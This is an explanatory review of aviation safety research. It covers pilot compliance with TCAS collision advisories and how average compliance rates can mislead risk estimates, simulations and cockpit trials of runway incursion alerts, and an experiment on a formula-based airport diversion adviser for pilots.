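The tree also includes the conflict that led to the Überlingen collision, which happened less than two months after EUROCONTROL released the study. A controller is already involved in about 20% of encounters on a collision course. The controller's instruction contradicts TCAS in 9.3% of those, and the pilot follows the controller in 8.8% of the contradictions. This means the pilot follows a controller's instruction over TCAS in about 1 in 600 encounters on a collision course.

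### How much compliance matters in the tree

With the reference probabilities, the full-system risk ratio was 21.5%. Chabert and Arino then changed some of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Full-system risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 60% of pilots follow their commands | 24.3% |
| 82% follow, fewer than half of them promptly (reference) | 21.5% |
| 100% follow, fewer than half of them promptly | 19.3% |
| 100% follow, all promptly | 14.6% |
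| Reference pilots, but every aircraft has TCAS | 6.4% |
| Every aircraft has TCAS and every pilot follows promptly | 1.3% |
| Reference pilots, but nobody can avoid traffic by eye | 50.0% |

Raising compliance from 60% to 100% lowers the risk ratio by 5 percentage points, so by this measure the effect of pilots' choices seems modest. Responding promptly has about as large an effect. The slow pilots in the model wait 9 seconds, then climb or descend at 500 feet per minute. In the 25 seconds available to the airliner in the opening example, such a pilot would move about 120 feet vertically, compared with about 460 feet for the standard response.

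Compliance has a small effect here partly because about 30% of the aircraft have no TCAS, so many of the remaining near-collisions involve no command to follow. If every aircraft has TCAS, better pilot responses reduce the risk ratio from 6.4% to 1.3%. The other reason is the assumption that pilots who ignore TCAS usually avoid the traffic by eye, which means that ignoring it does little harm. The estimated effect of compliance would be larger if pilots were assumed to avoid traffic by eye less often.

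The same study's results were much worse at high altitude. Above about 29,500 feet with the new 1,000-foot spacing, the logic risk ratio was 30.4% if every pilot followed the commands and 86.1% if 20% ignored them. There were few near-collisions for TCAS to prevent, and it created new ones when only one crew responded.

In one simulated encounter, an aircraft was descending towards another in level flight and would have passed it with a vertical gap of 950 feet. TCAS told the descending crew to climb and the level crew to descend. The level crew obeyed, and TCAS then told them to descend faster. The other crew ignored the command to climb and kept descending, and the gap shrank to almost nothing. When both crews followed their commands, the gap was 1,000 feet.

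The prediction of 86.1% was far too pessimistic. After the new spacing came into use, Raynaud and Arino repeated the analysis with radar recordings from the busiest European sectors and flight recordings from four airlines, and estimated a risk ratio of about 1.7%. Pilots responded to about 90% of commands in the flight recordings, most aircraft at those heights carried TCAS, and the real encounters were easier to resolve than those at lower altitudes. Because so many inputs changed at once, we can't tell how much of the difference came from each.

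Part of the difference may also come from the denominator. A risk ratio depends on the estimated number of near-collisions without TCAS, and Raynaud and Arino warn that changing this estimate changes the ratio even when TCAS stays the same. They therefore also gave the absolute risk, which fell from about one collision in 59 million flight hours to about one in 3.3 billion. Pilots' behaviour was the main influence on the result. The remaining risk would have been about half as large if all crews had followed TCAS instead of sometimes following a late instruction from the controller. About a third of the remaining risk was induced risk, from encounters in which one pilot manoeuvred against the TCAS command.

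### Why an average compliance rate can mislead

All of these calculations use a single probability that pilots will follow a command, or one probability for each broad type of encounter. This gives the right answer only if pilots' compliance is unrelated to how much the command would help.

Let n be the probability that an encounter ends in a near-collision without TCAS. Let b be the amount by which following TCAS reduces that probability, and p the probability that the pilot follows it. If the pilot follows, the risk is n − b, and if not, it stays at n. The average of these two outcomes is:

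p(n − b) + (1 − p)n = n − pb

To find the risk for a whole airspace, an analyst averages this over all encounters. Writing E for the average, the remaining risk is E[n] − E[pb]. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together:

Remaining risk = E[n] − E[p]E[b] − Cov(p, b)

A calculation that uses a constant compliance rate leaves out the covariance between how likely pilots are to follow TCAS and how much following it would reduce the risk. If pilots are less likely to follow TCAS in the encounters where following it would help most, the covariance is negative and the true risk is higher than calculated. If they mostly disregard commands that would have made little difference, the covariance is positive and the true risk is lower.

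An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 90% of encounters are fairly harmless and 10% are dangerous:

| | Harmless encounters (90%) | Dangerous encounters (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without TCAS, n | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| Reduction if the pilot follows, b | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Probability of following, p | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Without TCAS, the average risk is 0.9 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0608. The reduction pilots actually achieve is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0183. This leaves a risk of 0.0425, so the risk ratio is 0.70.

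Now suppose an analyst knows only the average compliance rate, 66%, and applies it to every encounter. The average reduction available is 0.049, and 66% of that is about 0.0323. The remaining risk appears to be about 0.0285 and the risk ratio 0.47. The true risk is about 50% higher than calculated, even though the analyst's average compliance rate and model of TCAS are both correct.

The average compliance rate alone leaves the safety benefit very uncertain. With the same 66% average, pilots could follow every command in the dangerous encounters and 62% of the others, for a risk ratio of 0.25, or they could ignore every command in the dangerous encounters and follow 73% of the others, for a ratio of 0.89.

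The covariance also gives a way to judge pilots' use of other information. If a crew declines a command because they have correctly seen that the other aircraft is clear, b is close to zero and declining adds little risk. If following the command would cause a collision, b is negative and declining reduces the risk. Pilots who could reliably recognize these cases would make TCAS safer than the average compliance rate suggests. Carpenter advises pilots not to try, because they cannot tell from safety studies when TCAS will fail.

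### Measuring compliance encounter by encounter

*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) tested whether this problem arises with real pilots. Londner and Moss used 80,955 encounters from US radar recordings made between 2008 and 2016. In each one, TCAS first commanded a climb or descent and never reversed it. They kept their 2017 paper's lenient compliance test, which required only 400 feet per minute in the commanded direction.

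They then looked for features of the encounter that predicted compliance, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows join variables, and each variable's probability depends directly only on those with arrows pointing to it. Software learned the arrows from the recordings, with a limit of five pointing to any variable. Five features had arrows pointing to the pilot's response, starting with the most influential:

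- whether the command opposed the aircraft's current climb or descent
- whether the two aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the command was to climb or to descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the aircraft's vertical speed.

The resulting table gives the probability of compliance for each combination of these features. Overall, pilots complied with 56% of the commands. Away from parallel approaches, they complied with 58% of climb commands and 69% of descend commands. When a command opposed the aircraft's vertical motion, pilots complied 47% of the time away from parallel approaches and 7% of the time on them.

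The lowest probability of compliance in the table was about 4%, for a command to climb, and the highest was nearly 100%, for a command to descend. Both come from almost the same situation, in which an aircraft on a parallel approach is descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute with another less than a nautical mile away. An aircraft descending at that rate already meets the test for complying with "Descend". The simplest explanation for both figures is that the pilots continued their landings. These two situations make up 14% of the recordings, so part of the variation in measured compliance may have little to do with whether pilots trusted the command.

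The table still predicted responses better than any constant rate. With compliance scored as 1 and noncompliance as 0, its typical error was 0.39, compared with about 0.50 for a constant rate of 56%. Much of the variation remained unexplained, as one would expect if pilots also acted on things the radar didn't record.

### The effect on calculated risk

Recordings of ordinary flights contain too few near-collisions to calculate risk from, so Londner and Moss applied their table to 3,976,080 simulated encounters. These came from a model of US air traffic that deliberately includes many dangerous encounters, and each was weighted by how likely it was in reality. The table covered only encounters that began with a climb or descend command, which accounted for about 20% of the weighted total but 88% of the risk without TCAS.

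The traffic model contained no parallel approaches, so the 4% compliance rate did not affect the results. The lowest rate the recordings supported elsewhere was about 19%, for a command to climb given to pilots who were descending fast close to another aircraft. Compliance averaged 66% across the simulated encounters.

Londner and Moss compared the table with a constant compliance rate of 66%. Average compliance was the same in both calculations, and pilots who complied always responded with the standard delay and strength. But the risk ratio was 21% higher with the table when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did. These are relative increases, so a ratio of 0.100 would become 0.121 or 0.111. The covariance in the formula was negative because simulated pilots were less likely to follow TCAS in many of the encounters where following it would have helped most.

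It is much less certain that real pilots behave this way. Compliance fell most in encounters where the aircraft were typically flying level and head-on, and a collision was likely unless someone responded. Some encounters in the radar recordings had the same five features but were very different, such as two aircraft taking off side by side. Those pilots probably had each other in sight and could safely have ignored TCAS. The table can't distinguish these situations, so it assigns the compliance rate of pilots taking off side by side to pilots facing a head-on collision.

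Londner and Moss acknowledge this problem. The radars didn't record whether pilots had seen the other aircraft or what they had heard on the radio, and both could affect the response. The recordings give some support to the harmless explanation, because when pilots didn't comply, the aircraft often passed at the normal vertical spacings of 500 or 1,000 feet. Some combinations of features had no recorded encounters, so the table gave them a default probability of 50%, which is below the average.

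The increases of 21% and 11% therefore illustrate how assuming a constant rate can cause errors better than they estimate the error in US airspace. If pilots mainly ignore commands when they can see that the other aircraft is clear, the true covariance could be smaller, or even positive. To find out, researchers would need to know what crews saw and heard in each encounter, which radar recordings don't show.

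The results could still matter for designing a collision avoidance system. For example, if following "Climb" would reduce the risk in an encounter by 0.40 and following "Descend" by 0.36, software that assumes perfect compliance would choose "Climb". But with the measured compliance rates of 58% for "Climb" and 69% for "Descend", the expected reductions would be about 0.23 and 0.25, so "Descend" would be the better command. Londner and Moss suggest that better models of pilot response could reveal such cases and lead to safer systems. They also warn that assuming a constant compliance rate can make comparisons between systems unfair, because it favours a system whose most important commands are the least likely to be followed.

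### When one or both crews ignore the command

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) compared TCAS with a development version of ACAS Xa, its successor for airliners. Stroeve created four sets of 50,000 encounters that would all end in a near-collision without either system. The sets differed in whether the aircraft turned, changed their vertical speed, did both or flew straight. Both aircraft always carried the same system, and he simulated most conditions 20 times with different random errors.

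He also varied how the pilots responded. In one condition, both crews always gave the standard response, and in another, one crew never responded. In two more, each crew had a 90% chance of following the first command, and the delay and strength of their response varied. "Stubborn" crews stuck to their first decision throughout the encounter. "Reconciliating" crews could change their minds, and had a 90% chance of following a later command if they had ignored the one before.

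The table shows how many near-collisions remained per 1,000 encounters, with TCAS first and ACAS Xa second:

| Flight paths | Both crews follow | One crew never follows | Stubborn crews | Crews who may reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.001 / 0 | 4.8 / 2.2 | 11.1 / 10.3 | 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Turns | 2.1 / 0.05 | 10.6 / 10.3 | 13.4 / 11.9 | 3.9 / 3.1 |
| Changes of vertical speed | 1.8 / 1.6 | 21.3 / 15.3 | 16.3 / 15.4 | 4.7 / 4.3 |
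| Both | 3.9 / 3.4 | 33.3 / 39.8 | 19.5 / 21.1 | 7.6 / 9.5 |

How pilots responded usually affected collision risk far more than which system they used. When the aircraft both turned and changed vertical speed, there were about 13% fewer near-collisions with ACAS Xa than with TCAS if everyone followed the commands. If one crew didn't, the number rose about 8-fold with TCAS and 12-fold with ACAS Xa.

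Pilot behaviour also changed which system did better in those complicated encounters. ACAS Xa outperformed TCAS when both crews gave the standard response, but did worse in the other three conditions, so testing only the standard response would have given the wrong ranking for those three. Stroeve draws no overall conclusion about which is safer, because his encounters did not reflect how often each kind occurs. All the encounters also took place near 12,000 feet, and he did not use the more accurate position broadcasts that ACAS Xa can receive.

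Stubborn crews did much worse than crews who could reconsider, mainly because in some encounters neither stubborn crew ever responds. If each crew ignores TCAS independently with probability 0.1, both ignore it in 1% of encounters. Those encounters account for 10 of the 11.1 near-collisions per 1,000 encounters on straight paths with TCAS. Assuming independence may be optimistic, since crews who can see each other's aircraft on a clear day may both decide to ignore their commands.

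The 10% figure may also be too low for the most dangerous encounters. Stroeve notes that it is similar to the overall share of European advisories to which crews didn't respond or responded in the wrong direction. For climb and descend commands, the share was 27%. If each crew independently ignored 27% of commands, neither would respond in about 73 of every 1,000 encounters. But as with Londner and Moss's data, some of those crews may have ignored TCAS only because they could see that they were safe.

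How often crews reconsider is harder to establish. Stroeve cites European radar data in which pilots followed later commands considerably better than first ones. But the data included few commands that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, and pilots responded poorly to most of these, at least by the stricter of the two tests. It is therefore optimistic to assume a 90% chance that a crew will follow the second command after ignoring the first.

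### Validating ACAS Xa

Before regulators accept a new collision avoidance system, its developers and aviation authorities compare it with the old one in large simulations. According to Stroeve, these validation studies have mostly allowed for non-compliance with a simple formula. Analysts run each encounter once with both crews responding and once with only one crew responding. For a compliance rate R, they then calculate:

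Risk = R × (risk if both respond) + (1 − R) × (risk if one responds)

The formula leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. For Stroeve's straight encounters with TCAS and 90% compliance, it gives about 0.5 near-collisions per 1,000, while his simulation of stubborn crews gave 11.1. The formula gives the right answer if one crew can be relied on to respond and only the other is in doubt, but it can greatly underestimate the risk if both crews might ignore TCAS.

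The usual treatment of altimeter errors can also underestimate collision risk. Analysts have generally simulated an encounter without the errors, then adjusted the final gap between the aircraft to allow for them. But a small error can also change which command a crew gets. Stroeve simulated one encounter twice with identical flight paths, slightly different sensor errors and only one crew responding. In one run, that crew got TCAS commands to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In the other, the crew got commands to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the vertical gap was 53 feet. In the sets of encounters with turns or changes of vertical speed, the usual method underestimated the risk by 9% to 39% for ACAS Xa and by 5% to 7% for TCAS.

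EUROCONTROL's 2022 validation of ACAS Xa used encounters modelled on European traffic, which makes them more representative than Stroeve's encounters. Stroeve reports that in this validation, ACAS Xa improved safety over TCAS by 16% to 24% if pilots followed the commands, and by 47% if one crew did not. This larger advantage when a crew failed to respond is the opposite of what Stroeve found in his complicated encounters. The mix of traffic may explain the difference. Straight flight paths are far more common in practice, and in Stroeve's straight encounters with one unresponsive crew, ACAS Xa resulted in 53% fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

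The validation also found that ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories. Experience with false alarms in other systems suggests that pilots might believe advisories more readily if fewer were unneeded. A simulation in which pilots respond equally well to both systems can't capture that benefit, or show whether pilots would comply less often because they saw fewer advisories and had less practice following them.

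## Runway incursion alerts in a simulation of pilots and controllers

Most of the TCAS calculations represent a pilot only as a probability of following a command. Researchers at NLR, the Dutch national aerospace laboratory, and Delft University of Technology used a more detailed, agent-based simulation to study runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway or its protected area by mistake. The simulation models each pilot, controller and machine separately, and the collision risk results from how they interact.

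In the main scenario, one aircraft begins its take-off with permission while a second approaches on a taxiway that crosses the runway 1,000 metres ahead. The second crew are lost and think they are on an ordinary taxiway, so they pass the stopbar (a row of red lights across the taxiway) and roll towards the runway. Two automated alerts can warn the controller, but not the pilots. One sounds when an aircraft passes a lit stopbar, and the other when an aircraft is close to the runway centreline while another is accelerating towards it. In *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation*, Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues (2013) concluded that such alerts "do not really reduce the safety risk".

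### One simulated incursion

Stroeve and Blom (2005) describe an earlier version of the model in *Human Performance Modelling for Accident Risk Assessment of Active Runway Crossing Operation*. Each simulated person has beliefs about where the aircraft are, how fast they are moving and what their crews intend. These beliefs change only when the person looks, hears a call or notices an alert, so they can be out of date or wrong. Tasks also compete for attention, so a pilot busy with one may start another late.

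A single run goes roughly as follows:

1. The computer sets the starting conditions, including the types of aircraft, when the taxiing aircraft nears the runway, and whether the radio, radar tracking and alerts are working.
2. Both pilots look outside at random moments. The taxiing pilot keeps a poorer lookout than he would if he knew a runway was ahead.
3. The pilot taking off recognises the conflict if he sees the other aircraft too close to the centreline. The taxiing pilot recognises it if he is near the centreline and sees the other aircraft speeding towards him.
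4. The controller recognises it if he sees that the aircraft has passed the stopbar, or if he responds to an alert. He may misread the situation even with an alert sounding.
5. The controller tells both crews by radio to stop. The call may be delayed, and a pilot may take it in late or not at all.
6. A pilot who knows about the conflict brakes, unless the taxiing aircraft is already too close to the centreline or the other is too fast to stop in time.

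Collisions are so rare that simulating ordinary take-offs until enough collisions occurred would take far too long. Stroeve and Blom therefore estimated separately how often a lost crew passes the stopbar (3.5 times in 100,000 take-offs) and simulated only what happens next. In good visibility, 1.7 in 10,000 of these incursions ended in a collision. Multiplying the two rates gives 6 collisions per billion take-offs.

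They did the same for crews who know they are crossing a runway but wrongly believe they have permission. That mistake is nearly six times as common as the first, but about 30 times less likely to lead to a collision, because the pilot keeps a better lookout. Together, the two mistakes cause about one collision per 140 million take-offs.

### Who prevents the collision

To find out how much each person contributes, Stroeve and Blom stopped them from watching for conflicts, one at a time. The table shows collisions per 10,000 incursions by a lost crew in good visibility:

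| Who is watching | Alerts working | Alerts not working |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots and the controller | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Both pilots only | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Taxiing pilot and controller | 4.0 | 17 |
| Pilot taking off and controller | 94 | 110 |

The figure was 890 when nobody was watching. Even then, more than 90% of incursions ended safely because one aircraft happened to pass in front of or behind the other.

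In the simulation, the taxiing pilot has by far the largest effect on collision risk. If he doesn't look, the risk rises about 55-fold, even when everyone else is watching and the alerts are working. When everyone is watching, the alerts prevent only about one collision per 20,000 incursions.

Bouarfa and colleagues later simulated all 16 combinations of with or without each of the two pilots, the controller's lookout and the alerts, running each combination a million times. In their version, a controller who wasn't looking outside could still respond to an alert. Switching off the alerts while everyone was watching raised the collision risk by about 10%. A million runs with everything working produced about 170 collisions, so that increase would mean about 17 more. Chance could easily produce a difference that size, so the result is compatible with the alerts having no benefit when everyone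 is watching.

But the alerts were very useful in some of the other combinations. They reduced the risk by a factor of 6.5 when the pilot taking off wasn't watching, and by a factor of 46 when the controller wasn't looking outside either and only the taxiing pilot was watching. The value of the same equipment depended on what people could find out without it.

### Why the relayed warning comes late

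Under the intended procedure, the controller notices the conflict first and warns the pilots. In the simulation, the taxiing pilot sometimes noticed it before the controller. If he saw it early, he stopped and the alert added nothing. If he wasn't looking, his only warning was the controller's call, which often came after he had started to cross.

An example with invented numbers shows how little time there is to warn the pilot. Suppose an aircraft passes a stopbar 90 metres from the centreline at 20 knots, needs 25 metres to brake and must stop 30 metres short of the centreline. The pilot has to start braking within 35 metres, which the aircraft covers in about 3.4 seconds. If the controller takes three seconds to recognise the alert and another three to speak, those six seconds exceed the time available.

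Lane (2015) writes that tower alerts at European airports trigger 30 to 45 seconds before a potential impact. Alerts can come that early only if the software can already predict the conflict, and it can't distinguish a lost crew approaching a stopbar from a crew about to stop there.

The pilot taking off usually has longer to respond to the controller's call. This is why the alerts help so much when he isn't watching. They prompt the controller to call him, and he can still brake.

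### Poor visibility and warnings in the cockpit

Bouarfa and colleagues simulated only good visibility, and their general statement about alerts doesn't hold in poor visibility. Stroeve (2016), in *Runway Collision Risk*, summarised results for both conditions, and for a system that warns both crews directly as well as the controller. Using his reduction factors, the chance of a collision after a lost crew starts to cross is:

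| Alerts | Good visibility | Visibility of 400 to 1,500 metres along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Controller only | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 760 |
| Controller and both cockpits | About 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 6,200 |

In poor visibility, the tower alert removes about three quarters of the risk. Pilots are much less likely to see the conflict themselves, so a late warning is often the only one they get. Adding direct warnings removes about 97% of the risk, which makes poor visibility slightly safer than good visibility with no alerts.

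Even if poor visibility is uncommon, it can determine whether a tower alert is worthwhile. Suppose 5% of these incursions happen in poor visibility. With no alerts, those incursions would account for more than half of collisions, and a tower alert that had no effect in good visibility would still cut total collisions by about 40%.

### Agent-based simulation compared with event trees

Many safety studies use an event tree instead, as EUROCONTROL's TCAS study did. For a runway incursion, its branches would cover whether each pilot notices the conflict and whether the alert works. Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013), in *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, compared the two methods on the same scenario. According to Stroeve, the event-based assessment gave a considerably lower collision risk because it didn't adequately account for how the contributions of the pilots,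 the controller and the alert depend on one another.

A tree can easily underestimate the risk if several protections fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three protections fails in 10% of incursions. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 1 incursion in 1,000. But if 1% of incursions develop too fast for anybody to respond, all three fail in those, and the true figure is about ten times higher.

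Dependence can also make the true risk lower than a simple multiplication suggests. In Bouarfa and colleagues' simulation, the alerts reduced the risk by a factor of 4.2 when nobody was looking outside. When the taxiing pilot was the only one watching, there were about 180 collisions per 10,000 incursions without alerts and about 4 with them. An analyst who assumed that the alerts always reduced the risk by a factor of 4.2 would have expected about 43 collisions with alerts.

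Each pilot may be able to prevent a collision when the other can't. Early in the take-off, the departing aircraft is slow enough to stop after a call from the controller. Later it can't stop, but by then the taxiing pilot can see it coming. This is conjecture, but a list of yes-or-no events tends to miss timing effects like this.

An event tree can represent these effects if the analyst gives each branch its own probability, but those probabilities are hard to estimate. Stroeve and Blom asked pilots and controllers how well they could prevent a collision after an incursion. The experts' estimates of the controller's contribution were much higher than the simulation's. Stroeve and Blom thought the experts had trouble allowing for the timing of everyone's actions. That is plausible, but it assumes the simulation is correct, and there are too few real collisions of this kind to check either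 estimate directly.

### What the result depends on

The simulation results published between 2005 and 2016 all come from closely related models. Bouarfa and colleagues used NLR's software, so their agreement with Stroeve and Blom does not independently confirm the results. The researchers took their figures for human performance from observation, real-time simulations and expert interviews.

NLR's method includes a step for estimating how much each assumption could bias the result. Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2009), in *Systemic accident risk assessment in air traffic by Monte Carlo simulation*, combined simulations of the same runway crossing with this kind of validation. *Safety assessment of a future taxi into position and hold operation* (2013) used sensitivity analysis and feedback from operational experts for a related operation, in which aircraft line up on the runway and wait. These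 checks can reveal an implausible assumption and show how much it matters, but they can't show that the model includes everything important.

The most worrying assumption is about how taxiing pilots look out for other traffic. By Stroeve and Blom's figures, if 1 lost crew in 50 never looked for other traffic, the overall risk in good visibility would roughly double. The tower alert would still reduce the risk by only a small percentage, because it comes too late for most of those crews.

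False alerts could also make controllers slower to respond than the model assumes. In NETALERT's *A-SMGCS* (2013), an account of tower alerts in Switzerland, almost 90% of false alerts came from double tracks or "ghost" tracks, where the equipment displayed an aircraft that wasn't there. The simulation includes a probability that the controller fails to recognise a conflict after an alert, but the right probability would depend on how many of these false alerts the controller has seen.

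The choice of scenario also matters, because a tower alert has very little time to work when a lost crew crosses a runway. *Preventing Runway Conflicts*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined real conflicts and judged that surface radar with a tower alert would have been the best remedy in about a third of them. Such alerts suited conflicts that equipment could detect early, particularly those involving an aircraft on final approach. The finding that tower alerts hardly help therefore does not necessarily apply to every kind of incursion.

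### Trials with warning lights and sounds

The simulated pilots brake whenever they recognise a conflict in time, but real pilots may doubt or misunderstand a warning. Trials in a cockpit simulator can measure how often this happens. McGarry and Moertl (2006), in *Results of Human-In-The-Loop Simulation Evaluating an Enhanced Runway Safety System*, tested direct warnings with 12 pilots at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. One MITRE employee acted as the second pilot. Another played a controller, following a script and often giving a clearance that led to a conflict.

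Three of the four warnings used airport lights that surveillance equipment switched on without any action by the controller. Red runway entrance lights meant that taxiing crews should not enter the runway, and red take-off hold lights on the runway meant that departing crews should not take off. For landing crews, the lights that normally show the correct approach angle flashed, and the take-off hold lights came on. The fourth warning was a spoken message in the cockpit.

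The take-off hold lights had the clearest effect. The experimenters ran two scenarios both with and without them. In those scenarios, 11 of 12 take-offs without the lights led to a safety incident, meaning an event with some chance of a collision, compared with 1 of 12 with the lights. Including three scenarios run only with the lights, there were 2 incidents in 30 take-offs with them.

The evidence for runway crossings is much weaker. Two of the six pilots without entrance lights crossed in front of departing traffic, as did one of the six with lights, and chance could easily explain the difference. In another crossing scenario, all six pilots stopped at the lights even though the controller had cleared them to cross.

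Even without a warning, every pilot approaching an occupied runway broke off the landing and avoided an incident, so the approach lights couldn't reduce the number of incidents. But the lights led pilots to break off earlier, about 6,600 feet from the runway on average instead of 3,800.

The few failures involved several different problems:

- One pilot saw the entrance lights, asked his colleague about them and crossed anyway. He was taxiing fast and had permission from the controller.
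- One continued his take-off because he thought the lights were for an aircraft landing behind him. The same lights could serve either purpose.
- One didn't notice the take-off hold lights and stopped only when he saw the other aircraft.
- One heard the spoken warning just before touchdown, saw no aircraft on the runway and landed. The conflicting aircraft was approaching an intersecting runway.

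In the first, second and fourth cases, the pilot noticed the warning but had other information that made it seem irrelevant or less urgent. A simulation that assumes pilots brake once they recognise a conflict may therefore overestimate the benefit of direct warnings, including the 31-fold reduction when visibility is poor.

McGarry and Moertl also summarise a 2005 trial of earlier versions. Entrance lights eliminated unsafe crossings at the tested intersections, take-off hold lights reduced unsafe take-offs by 86%, arrival lights reduced unsafe landings by 63% and a sound in the cockpit reduced them by 80%. Some pilots missed the lights. The sound was too quiet, and pilots sometimes thought it disagreed with what they saw or were unsure whether to follow it or the controller.

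When pilots had no warning, nearly every take-off in the 2006 comparison led to an incident, but only 1 incursion in several thousand in the NLR simulation ended in a collision. These results are compatible because an incident is much less serious than a collision, and MITRE timed the traffic in its trials to create conflicts, while most of the simulated aircraft would have missed each other by luck. The trials can't estimate collision risk, because measuring a risk of 1 in 5,000 would require many thousands of runs. In both the trials and the simulation, a warning was more useful if it reached the pilot without passing through the controller.

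### Runway alerts in the cockpit

Around 2000, airline pilots tested a cockpit warning system for runway conflicts on NASA's Boeing 757 at Dallas-Fort Worth. FlightGlobal reported that the system combined a moving map of the taxiways and runways with spoken and visual warnings.

A newer system, SURF-A, works with the EGPWS terrain warning equipment. According to Aerospace Testing International, it sounds an alert if it detects another aircraft in a zone around the runway and predicts a collision in less than 30 seconds. It also displays a text message, but the sound matters more because pilots are looking outside at that stage. The system gets the other aircraft's position from ADS-B broadcasts, which arrive about once a second, and it needs several broadcasts to tell whether an aircraft is taxiing or taking off. In the earlier example, the taxiing pilot had only 3.4 seconds to start braking,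 so even a direct warning could come too late for him, though it might still help the crew taking off.

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Pilot warnings help to avoid airfield collisions* describes two versions of a similar warning that European researchers have validated. Airliners get a spoken alarm, and business jets also get a visual alert on a moving map of the airport. Both versions depend on sufficiently good ADS-B data.

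That dependence matters because the obstacle may be a vehicle rather than an aircraft. On 12 February 2025, the crew of a Boeing 737 MAX 8 was taking off at night from Rio de Janeiro's Galeão airport, with the controller's permission, when they saw an airport vehicle on the centreline. They were about to lift off at 156 knots and could not avoid hitting it, according to SKYbrary's *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* (2022, since updated). A cockpit alert based on ADS-B could have warned them earlier only if the vehicle had been broadcasting its position.

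## AI advice on where to divert

A flight has to divert to another airport when a failure, a sick passenger, bad weather or an airport closure keeps it from landing at its destination. The crew usually has minutes to choose where to go, compared with seconds to respond to a collision or runway alert. The choice depends on weather reports, charts, runway data, fuel, the company's wishes and what controllers know, all of which pilots have to collect from separate sources.

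Many airlines train crews to decide where to divert by following a fixed order of steps called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause for thought before the decision. Software can help at the start by gathering facts, or at the end by recommending an airport.

### Four versions of one adviser

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared these two kinds of help in an experiment with 32 pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and their median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, with a tablet alongside, and thought aloud while choosing where to divert.

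The tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with runway and weather data, flying time and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- The baseline version showed the table once an emergency had begun, without any advice.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow and red cells showed where an airport barely met a requirement or failed it.
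- The continuous version was available throughout the flight and used coloured cells to point out possible problems, such as a wet runway. In an emergency the colours changed to suit the situation, since a crosswind that is normally harmless may matter after an engine failure. It never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

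The study calls the adviser AI, but it used a hand-tuned formula and was not trained on data. The formula scored each airport on each requirement and added up the weighted scores, penalizing failure to meet a requirement more than it rewarded exceeding one. Factors missing from the formula had no effect on the total, however important they were. The experimenters told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table.

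### Three diversions

In the first scenario, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva. The system ranked Paris Charles de Gaulle first, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca. Four pilots consulted beforehand had preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected some resistance to the recommendation. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro. Those 31 included seven of the eight pilots who received no advice, so the recommendation doesn't seem to explain the choice.

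In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too. In the real event the scenario was based on, Hanover had filled up. The system had no information about traffic, and the researchers wanted to know whether pilots would consider it themselves. If a pilot raised the question, the researchers said Hanover was running out of room.

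| | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Avoided it because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided it only for other reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rise from one pilot to six is the study's best evidence that a recommendation can make a decision worse. If recommendations had no effect, a rise at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues compared three versions with the baseline, so the probability of such a rise occurring by chance in at least one comparison is higher than 2%.

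The pilots' reasons weaken the evidence further. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover because they preferred Berlin, and didn't mention traffic. Five baseline pilots thought of traffic, compared with two in the recommendation group, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In the combined group, as many pilots thought of traffic as in the baseline group.

The case for continuous support over recommendations is also uncertain. Four pilots chose Hanover with continuous support and six with recommendations, and a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The coloured cells may have pushed pilots towards Hanover. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, which the system marked in red. Baseline pilots saw the same braking report without the colour and dismissed it, but many of the others found the red hard to ignore, even though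 they judged the runway safe.

The experiment also could not have shown much benefit from the advice, because in each scenario seven of the eight baseline pilots already made the choice that most other pilots or the researchers favoured. To find out whether advice improves decisions, researchers would need scenarios that pilots often get wrong without it.

### Starting from the answer

In the heart-attack scenario, pilots who were given only recommendations tended to start from Casablanca and look for reasons against it. Six of the eight pilots with the combined version already had an airport in mind when the recommendation appeared, and they took the recommendation as confirmation.

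Starting from the recommended answer may make it harder for pilots to notice what is missing. In the Hamburg scenario, three pilots in the recommendation group ignored the ranking and worked out their own options. Two of them thought of traffic, and nobody else in the group did. This resembles automation bias, except that no gauge showed the missing fact and the pilots had to think of it themselves.

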